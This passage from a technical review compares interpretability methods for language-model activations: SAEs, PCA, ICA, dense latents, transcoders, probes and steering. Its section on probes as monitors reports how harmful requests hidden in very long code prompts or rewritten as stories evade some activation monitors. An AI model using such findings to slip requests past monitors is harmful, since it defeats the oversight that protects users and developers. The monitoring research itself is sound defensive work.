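Two latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so matching directions alone don't show that they have the same function. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that the coefficients of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while those of a latent and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. So a stable latent usually has one real counterpart, rather than just a neighbor in a shared subspace.

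Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matched latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a latent's contribution from every position in an image, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. He did the same with its match from another training run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

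Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the dictionary. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed when the other SAE had a frozen random decoder, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. This test separates trained dictionaries from random ones much more sharply than RAVEL or sparse probing did for Korznikov and colleagues, though they used different models.

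### What should an evaluation report?

A comparison of PCA with sparse dictionaries needs to show reconstruction over a range of budgets. PCA always reconstructs better at full width but usually worse at 64 coefficients, so choosing a single budget can decide the result in advance. Benson and colleagues plot the variance explained against the number of active components for several SAEs, PCA, independent component analysis and a frozen random decoder. For language models, the same plot should leave out the first principal component or show it separately.

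A second curve should show the rise in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the activations, since the variance explained doesn't predict it.

Legibility scores need a random control that goes through the same procedure. For an SAE, the control could be an SAE with a frozen encoder or one trained on a random model. For PCA, a random rotation of the axes is a good choice because it reconstructs the activations just as well when all components are kept. An interpretability score of 0.90 is much more impressive if the control scores 0.55 than if it scores 0.87.

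Measuring stability requires at least one more run or, for PCA, a new sample of data. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside the share of latents that never activate and the share that are duplicates. For a claim about one particular latent, that latent's stability across runs matters more than the average. The latent should also have a similar effect on the output in each run.

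## Can one decomposition be both complete and readable?

PCA's components are hard to read, but any other set of axes for the same space covers exactly as much, so an analyst can look for more readable axes without losing coverage. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this, and recent results suggest that it works much better on language models than earlier tests implied. However, it can't return more components than the activation has dimensions. A second approach uses a few dense components for the part of the activation that is always present and a sparse dictionary for the rest. This can improve the dictionary, but researchers have so far interpreted little of the dense part.

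### Rotating the axes costs no coverage

Let the columns of $V$ be the first $k$ principal directions, so that the coefficients are $z=V^T(x-\mu)$. Now multiply $V$ by any $k\times k$ rotation matrix $R$ and use the columns of $VR$ as the directions instead. The new coefficients are $R^Tz$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\mu+(VR)(R^Tz)=\mu+Vz,$$

because $RR^T$ is the identity matrix. Both sets of axes give the same reconstruction of every input. The FVU is therefore the same, and so is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Neither measure can favor one set of axes over another, which leaves the analyst free to choose them for legibility alone.

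Rotating the $k$ components doesn't change how much variance they explain together, but it can change how much is lost when the analyst drops one. Suppose two principal components have variances 9 and 1. Dropping the smaller one leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. After a 45-degree rotation, both have variance 5, so dropping either leaves 50% unexplained.

Psychologists have rotated axes in this way since the 1930s, as part of factor analysis. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of students who take an exam with many questions. Two principal components may summarize the answers well but have no clear meaning. After a rotation, one axis might represent linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability, and the summary is exactly as accurate as before.

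The most popular rotation is *varimax*, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. Rescale the principal components to equal variance, and let $c_{i\ell}$ be the coefficient of component $\ell$ on input $i$ after the rotation. Varimax then maximizes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{i\ell}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared coefficients. It is large when a component has a few very large coefficients and many close to zero, so varimax favors components that are nearly off on most inputs.

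The data contain information about the right axes if the underlying factors are independent and don't follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Critics objected that if all rotations fit equally well, the choice between them can't reveal anything about the world, and Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that this is true for Gaussian factors. Rohe and Zeng answer with James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same after every rotation.

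### Why sparse features stand out

A common measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian is its *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of its distance from the mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and the *excess kurtosis* is whatever a variable has above that. Suppose two independent features lie along perpendicular axes, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $K$. Along an axis at angle $\theta$ to the first feature, the coefficient has an excess kurtosis of

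$$K(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta).$$

The excess kurtosis along an axis is $K$ when the axis lies along either feature and only $K/2$ halfway between them. The variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA can't distinguish the two features from any other directions, but kurtosis can unless $K$ is zero.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. A feature that is either on or off has an excess kurtosis of 95 if it is on for 1% of inputs, and about 5 if it is on for 10%. More generally, Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis. The rarity that sparse autoencoders rely on therefore also allows a rotation to find features.

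Rohe and Zeng tried varimax on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recorded as a table of which words each article contains. They computed 50 principal components and set aside 12 that depended on relatively few articles. When they plotted the other 38 against each other, the articles formed streaks that pointed away from the center but didn't line up with the axes. Varimax rotated the axes to line up with the streaks, so an article with a high coefficient on one component usually had coefficients near zero on the rest.

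The closer the factors are to Gaussian, the more data the rotation may need. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), a sufficient number of samples for $k$ factors with kurtosis $\kappa$ is of the order of the larger of

$$\frac{k\log n}{(\kappa-3)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k^2\log^2 n}{\kappa-3}.$$

If the excess kurtosis falls from 1 to 0.1, the expression on the left grows a hundredfold. It is unclear whether the rotation needs that many.

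### How independent component analysis works

Varimax on its own gives perpendicular axes, but a network's features need not be perpendicular. ICA allows non-perpendicular axes by first whitening the activations, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coefficients as non-Gaussian as possible.

To see why this works, suppose that $x-\mu=Fs$, where the columns of the square matrix $F$ are the features' directions and $s$ holds their strengths, which are independent and have variance 1. The covariance of the activations is $C=FF^T$, and whitening gives

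$$C^{-1/2}(x-\mu)=(C^{-1/2}F)\,s.$$

The matrix in brackets is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), because multiplying it by its transpose gives $C^{-1/2}CC^{-1/2}=I$. So whitening makes the features perpendicular, whatever the original angles between them, and only the rotation is left to find.

Suppose two features lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart. PCA's first component lies halfway between them and its second is perpendicular to the first, so the components point along the sum and difference of the two features. ICA can recover the original features. With as many components as dimensions, it also reconstructs every activation exactly, because both of its steps are reversible.

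Barez and colleagues point out two assumptions of ICA that may fail in neural networks. The first is that features are independent, which is often false in language. For instance, the word "short" always starts with S. The second is that there are no more features than dimensions, which contradicts the superposition hypothesis. In the triangle of three features in a plane, if exactly one feature is active at a time, the kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction, so it can't be used to choose axes. Even with a better measure, ICA could return at most two components for the three features.

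### Fitting ICA to a language model

Liu and Han blame ICA's weak results in the 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M partly on the software. FastICA, the standard algorithm, adjusts the components step by step until they stop turning. On the activations of a language model it is often slow, and in many layers some components never settle. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation by its length before whitening, so that a few tokens with massive activations could no longer dominate the fit.
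- They accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and marked the others as unstable. The usual rule rejects the whole layer if a single component keeps turning.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed with a million activations, before any halving:

| Activations | All components must settle | 95% must settle |
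|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

Two of the changes affect coverage. Dividing each activation by its length discards the length, so an exact reconstruction needs one extra number per token. Halving the number of components reduces coverage more. FastICA normally keeps only as many leading principal components as it will return, then rotates within that space, so a layer with half the usual number of components covers only as much as PCA would with that same number.

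### Can people read the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of three models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They drew only from components that had settled. An annotator studied each component's strongest examples and proposed a label, then wrote sentences to test it. For a GPT-2 component labeled "After", the score was −22.7 on the word "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 on "through" in "The puppy ran through the ball". (The sign is arbitrary in ICA, and here the negative side carries the meaning.)

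Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 15 a less certain one, and 8 remained unclear. A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with new sentences. The tests fully supported 121 and partly supported 6. Many labels concern single words or short phrases, but others describe video-game talk, immigration policy, or a reference back to one of two alternatives.

Liu and Han's list of components also supports the idea that non-Gaussian directions are the readable ones. Six of the eight unclear components have an excess kurtosis below 1.5, compared with one of the 127 with confident labels. A nearly Gaussian component may be unreadable because the data barely determine its direction.

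These numbers don't show that ICA is more readable than a sparse autoencoder. The annotators didn't apply the same labeling procedure to SAE latents, principal components or randomly rotated axes. A patient expert who can run tests may find labels for many kinds of direction. The annotators also labeled only the side of each component that contained its strongest example.

As with other dense components, consistent top examples can hide how much else contributes to a coefficient, and an analyst can't work out the amount from kurtosis alone. Suppose half of a component's variance comes from a feature that is on for 1% of tokens, and the other half is Gaussian background from everything else. The excess kurtosis is then about 24, compared with 95 for the feature without the background. But a clean feature that is on for about 3.5% of tokens would also have an excess kurtosis of about 24.

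The small coefficients matter because ICA is still a dense decomposition. After whitening, each component has variance 1, so in a GPT-2 layer with all 768 components, the squared coefficients on a token add up to 768 on average. A coefficient of 10 contributes 100 to this sum. An analyst who reads the few strongest components on a token may understand each of them and still leave much of the activation in hundreds of small coefficients, whose values the component labels don't explain.

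ICA may also favor simple patterns. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs before it responds, and found that components with higher kurtosis tend to need fewer (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). A property that depends on a whole paragraph may be closer to Gaussian and so harder for ICA to isolate.

Some components, however, follow a topic over several words. In one sentence about a visit to a bank, a GPT-2 component labeled "financial" stayed active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The strongest SAE latents on the same sentence mostly peaked at one word or a short span.

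### Classification and deletion tests

Liu and Han also ran two of the SAEBench tests. In sparse probing, ICA did about as well as public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA. The gap between ICA and PCA is the most direct evidence for rotation. A complete PCA and a complete ICA cover the same space, so the gap must come mainly from the choice of axes, although dividing by the length could contribute. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their smaller dictionaries.

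In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), ICA did better than public SAEs when the test deleted a small or medium number of components. When the test deleted more, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. The project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, explains that 500 deletions remove much of ICA's small set of components. In GPT-2, ICA has at most 768 components, or 1,536 if each sign counts separately, as it does in this test. Deleting 500 therefore removes about a third of them, compared with under 2% of a dictionary with 32,000 latents.

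ICA's lead at small numbers of deletions has a similar explanation. A wide dictionary may divide "world news" among twenty latents, so deleting two of them leaves most of the concept intact. One ICA component may contain a larger share of the concept than one latent does.

TPP did badly in Chanin's audit of SAEBench, so it is a weak basis for either conclusion. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against relying on TPP alone.

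ICA can find at most as many components as the activations have dimensions. That is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, while a public SAE for the same model may have 16,000 or more latents. Many ICA components have only a moderately similar direction in the SAE's dictionary, and some have no similar direction, so the two methods find partly different things. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer before training a large dictionary. Some variants of ICA allow more components than dimensions, but they lose the simple reversibility that makes ordinary ICA complete.

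### Dense latents reflect real structure

A sparse dictionary is the wrong tool for any part of a model's representations that is never sparse. SAEs are trained to be sparse, but they still contain some *dense latents*, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are evidence that models do have such representations, though developers have often treated them as a fault and tried to train them away.

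Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training also didn't reduce the number of dense latents. Although the control matched only the number of latents and not the variance they carry, the result is hard to explain if dense latents are just an artifact of training.

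Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For pairs of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder weights by that of the decoder directions. For most latents active on more than 30% of tokens, the highest product with any other latent was above 0.9, which requires both similarities to be close to −1. The SAE therefore uses two latents to represent one signed quantity that a single dense component could represent.

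Many of the dense latents have an identifiable role:

| What the latents follow | Where they appear |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Mostly before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the text | All layers |
| Whether a word carries meaning (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | Early layers |
| Which of the text's current topics is active | Middle layers |
| How uncertain the model is about the next token | Last layers |
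| The first letter of the next token | Final layer |

It makes sense for a model to represent such quantities densely, since every token has a position in its sentence and every prediction has some uncertainty. Another pair reconstructs most of the first principal component.

The topic latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of such a pair and used a language model to judge which topic the continuation matched. For the pairs with the clearest effects, its judgments were inconclusive in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples for comparison came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents would probably fail a standard legibility test, which collects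 examples from many texts, even though they have a clear effect within each text.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that the latents may span the model's dense variables without lining up with them, which is the rotation problem again within a small subspace. ICA could help in principle if the variables are independent, even though they aren't sparse, because it needs them only to be non-Gaussian. For example, a position variable that takes every value equally often has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while a Gaussian has 0. If several of the variables are Gaussian, no method that relies on the shape of their distributions can separate them from each other.

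### Adding a dense path to a sparse autoencoder

A decomposition can provide for both kinds of structure by adding a few dense components to the sparse ones:

$$x\approx b+BAx+\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activation into $r$ coefficients, and $B$ expands them again. These coefficients are active on every token, while the sparse dictionary represents the rest of the activation. If $r$ equals the number of dimensions, the dense path can reconstruct everything without the dictionary, so the idea is useful only if a small $r$ is enough. Delisle and Tan treat the first principal component separately, which is the simplest case, with $r=1$.

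In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a dense path together with the SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, adding 24 dense components reduced the number of dense SAE latents by up to 84%. Sparse probing and TPP scores improved at the same sparsity for both SAE types they tried.

The dense path spanned almost the same subspace as the top 24 principal components. But deleting what the dense path captured multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, whereas deleting the 24 principal components multiplied it by 2.8. Two subspaces can overlap almost entirely and still differ in a direction that later layers depend on heavily. If they share 23 of 24 directions, for example, their overlap is 96%.

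A factor of 7.5 is also more than missing information alone should cause. Gemma-2-2B chooses among 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 256{,}000\approx12.5$ nats. If the model's normal loss is above 1.7 nats, multiplying it by 7.5 makes it worse than guessing. The damaged model must then be assigning high probability to wrong tokens, perhaps because later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. So the loss shows that the model depends on this subspace, but it's a poor measure of how much information the subspace holds.

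In a second test, which bears more directly on information, Deng and colleagues classified questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, by topic. Accuracy was 98.7% with the full activations and fell to chance after they removed the dense part. Deleting 2,048 topic-related SAE latents hardly changed accuracy. The result would be stronger if a new classifier trained on the activations without the dense part also failed.

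Ordinary SAEs do represent the dense part, but they spread it across many latents. Deleting the 787 latents most closely aligned with it multiplied the loss by only 2.9, presumably because the other latents still reconstructed much of it. Studying or removing this part of the activation would be much easier with 24 components than with hundreds of overlapping latents.

### Skip transcoders

The same idea works for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path beside the sparse latents and called the result a *skip transcoder*:

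$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2.$$

The extra path compensates for the small number of active latents. With 32 active latents, the transcoder's output can vary in at most 32 directions until a different set of latents becomes active, while a real MLP's output typically varies in many more. For example, if part of the MLP's behavior is to multiply its whole input by one half, 32 latents can't reproduce that in a space of 768 dimensions, but one fixed matrix can.

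The table gives detection scores and the rise in loss for skip transcoders and for ordinary SAEs trained on the MLP's output, all with 32 active latents.

| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
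| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders are better on both measures for every model, but the two gains have different causes. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues also trained transcoders without the linear path, which scored 78.7% on detection. Most of the improvement in legibility therefore came from predicting the layer's output from its input, and the linear path added about two points. The path mainly helped the model's loss, which rose by 0.73% with it and 1.23% without it. With 64 active latents, the increases were 0.59% and 1.46% respectively.

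Skip transcoders showed absorption about as often as SAEs did. Sparse probing results were also similar, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. The linear path reduces what the latents have to account for, but it doesn't solve the problems that come from sparsity itself.

### If the dense part stays unread

Legibility scores for these combined models cover only the sparse latents. A skip transcoder can therefore score well while a large part of the computation goes through a matrix that nobody has interpreted. For Gemma 2 2B, this matrix has 5.3 million entries. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work and suggest splitting it with a singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. This would order the directions by size, but directions of similar size could be mixtures, as in PCA.

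Moving structure into a dense path still has benefits. The path is the same linear map on every input, so an analyst knows exactly what it computes, even without knowing what the result means. Deng and colleagues' dense part also always lies in the same 24 dimensions, whereas an SAE's reconstruction error can point in a different direction on every token. A developer can record the 24 coordinates, test them for a known property, or change them and observe the effect.

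A small number of dimensions can still carry a lot of information. Twenty-four dimensions are about 1% of those in a Gemma-2-2B activation, but their signs alone could distinguish more than 16 million states. Deng and colleagues found the topic of an exam question in the dense part, although people hope to read that kind of content from the sparse part. The decomposition is also incomplete even with the dense path, because the sparse dictionary still leaves an error.

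Reading 24 components is at least manageable. Since rotating them within their subspace changes neither the coverage nor the dictionary, an analyst could try several sets of axes and keep the clearest. Labeling both ends of each axis would take 48 labels, or four hours at five minutes each. An axis's strongest examples may not be enough to label it, though. Sun and colleagues identified position signals by measuring correlations with sentence boundaries, and uncertainty signals by deleting a direction and measuring the change in the model's predictions. A label for a topic latent would have to describe a rule, such as "the topic now under discussion", and the analyst would have to read the surrounding text to know which topic that was.

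## Which method is better for detecting or steering a known behaviour?

A developer who can name a behaviour in advance and has examples of it may need only one well-chosen direction, without accounting for the rest of the activation. Directions learned from labelled examples work best for detection, ahead of both PCA and single SAE latents. They also do better in most tests of *steering*, which means changing activations to push the model's output towards or away from something. Carefully selected SAE latents can close much of the gap in steering, but a written instruction often works better than any of these methods.

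### Three ways to find a dense direction

People often treat several dense methods as one, although they use different information:

- *PCA without labels* finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most.
- *PCA on differences* subtracts the activations of paired prompts from each other and finds the main direction of the differences. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the behaviour.
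- *Directions learned from labels* need examples with and without the behaviour. The *difference of means* is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate and adds up the weighted coordinates to get a score.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the user wants to cause harm and −1 if not, each half of the time, so its variance is 1. The second depends on the topic and has a variance of 4. PCA without labels picks the topic axis because it has the larger variance. Applying PCA to the differences between randomly paired prompts gives the same result, because the covariance of the differences is exactly twice that of the activations.

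If both prompts in each pair have the same topic and only one is harmful, the topic cancels in the difference. Every difference is then $(2,0)$ or $(-2,0)$, and PCA finds the harm axis. The signs have to be mixed because PCA subtracts the mean, which would reduce identical differences to zero. The difference of means is also $(2,0)$, apart from sampling error, and doesn't require pairs.

A linear probe can find a different direction again. Suppose harmful intent raises the first coordinate by 1 and has no effect on the second, but both contain background noise with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier uses the direction

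$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which cancels much of the noise. Along this direction, harmful and harmless prompts are 1.67 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 along the first coordinate. But anyone who steers by adding $(1,-0.8)$ also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with harm. A good detector can therefore be a poor steering direction.

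### Detection on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested all these methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE latents and had a language model write texts that contain them. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over the four layers:

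| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| PCA on examples of the concept | 0.652 |

Most of the SAE's deficit comes from choosing the wrong latent, since using the labels to choose it closes 90% of the gap to the difference of means. Even that latent does no better than a classifier that only counts words, so many of these concepts must be easy to detect from vocabulary alone. Directions learned from labels also beat PCA and SAEs in MIB.

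PCA's low score applies only to PCA without labels. Wu and colleagues fitted it to texts that all contain the concept, so the main variation among them is probably something other than the concept. Fitting it to all the texts made no significant difference. They also ran PCA on differences between activations, but they paired the activations at random, so that score doesn't show how well the method would work with pairs of contrasting prompts.

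### Harmful intent in unfamiliar data

A safety detector has to work on inputs unlike its training data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

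The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in the request. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as listing synonyms.

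The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. SAE classifiers using up to about 20 latents matched the probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was coverage, because the SAE's reconstructions left out some information about harmful intent. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on these reconstructions instead of the original activations, its performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

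### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

One task could be unrepresentative, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and their co-authors collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from detecting ungrammatical sentences to recognising front-page headlines. They used the activation at the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The SAE classifiers were sparse probes like those in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents. The alternatives included small neural networks and logistic regression on either the activations or their leading principal components.

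They tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding SAE classifiers to their existing methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

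SAEs were supposed to help in harder conditions, so the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. (For wrong labels, the comparison was directly between one SAE classifier and logistic regression, because the validation labels were unreliable too.)

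SAE classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth condition, a change in the type of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text, but a reader could not tell from it that the latent would miss the French phrase.

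Letting the SAE classifiers use every token, by taking each latent's maximum over the text, raised the share of tasks on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The competing classifiers still used only the last token in that comparison. When they could use a learned weighted average over all tokens, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%.

### Did these tests suit SAEs?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that such tests say little about SAEs. Even a perfect decomposition into readable latents, he argued, might not produce classifiers that generalise better. To see why, write a linear probe's score in terms of the SAE's latents:

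$$w^Tx=w^Tb+\sum_i z_i(x)\,w^Td_i+w^T(x-\hat x).$$

Here $w$ holds the probe's weights, and the last term is the contribution of the SAE's error. If the SAE is perfect, this term is zero and the probe is already a weighted sum of latents. Restricting the probe to 20 latents removes information, which helps only if most of that information is misleading. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He would accept a test in which people read the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use.

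Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But one of the team replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. The reconstruction result supports this reply, since the reconstruction lost information that a perfect decomposition would have kept.

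The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointments, including AxBench, the 113 tasks, absorption and poor results on removing knowledge from models. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks on which they beat simpler methods. It planned instead to work on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, particularly for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

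### Probes as monitors

Developers have since built probes into the systems that serve their models. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now monitoring Gemini for attempts to get help with cyberattacks.

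They found that a good direction isn't enough if the monitor combines its scores badly. Some test prompts contained about 900,000 tokens of computer code with a short harmful request inserted. They trained all the probes below on short prompts only:

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
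| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short request. If a 100-token request adds 10 to the score of each of its tokens, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by only about 0.001. The second probe is trained the same way as the first but uses the highest moving average, so a short request stands out. But a long harmless prompt contains many windows, so it is more likely that one of them will score high by chance. Attention probes first transform each activation with a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. Combining them with short windows gave few missed requests and few false alarms.

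The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% with the least certain probe scores gives a lower error than using either alone, though these estimates are very uncertain.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe at Reflection AI for conversations in which the model uses tools over many steps. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation so far. They trained it on over a million labelled chunks of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. With alarm thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe found 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model that read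 the text instead of the activations, found 72.7%.

This comparison favours the probe, because its training labels were carefully produced using many language-model calls, while Kimi K3 judged each chunk in one call without special training. On single requests outside the training data, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. But the probe needs much less computation. Running it on a separate graphics processor reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the model's own processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

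Alfano and colleagues compare the designs of seven recent probes, including ones from Google and OpenAI. All seven are trained on labelled data, and none uses SAE latents. Several, including Reflection's, are not single linear directions. One direction may be enough for short texts, but long conversations also require a way to combine evidence across tokens.

### Steering on AxBench

To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of a direction to the activation, $x\to x+\alpha d$, and then run the remaining layers as usual. Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions while steering them towards one of the 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well the response included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give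 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

These are the averages over the same four layers:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 |
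| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.127 |
| PCA on examples of the concept | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than PCA. Correlated noise, as in the two-coordinate example, may be one reason. The labels also helped a great deal in choosing a latent for detection, but not for steering. ReFT-r1, which also changes the activation along a single direction, steered much better than the difference of means, so better steering directions exist. Its training directly rewards the model for producing text with the concept.

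The written instruction had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering is more interesting when instructions fail, for example when a user has talked the model out of following them, but AxBench's steering test doesn't include such cases.

### Choosing better latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect something in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next, and few do both. One latent in an early layer was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in a later layer promoted words such as "hair", and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

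To find latents of the second type, they first multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix, which shows the tokens that it should promote. Then they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. The result is the latent's *output score*. On AxBench, with Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with high output scores improved steering:

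| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
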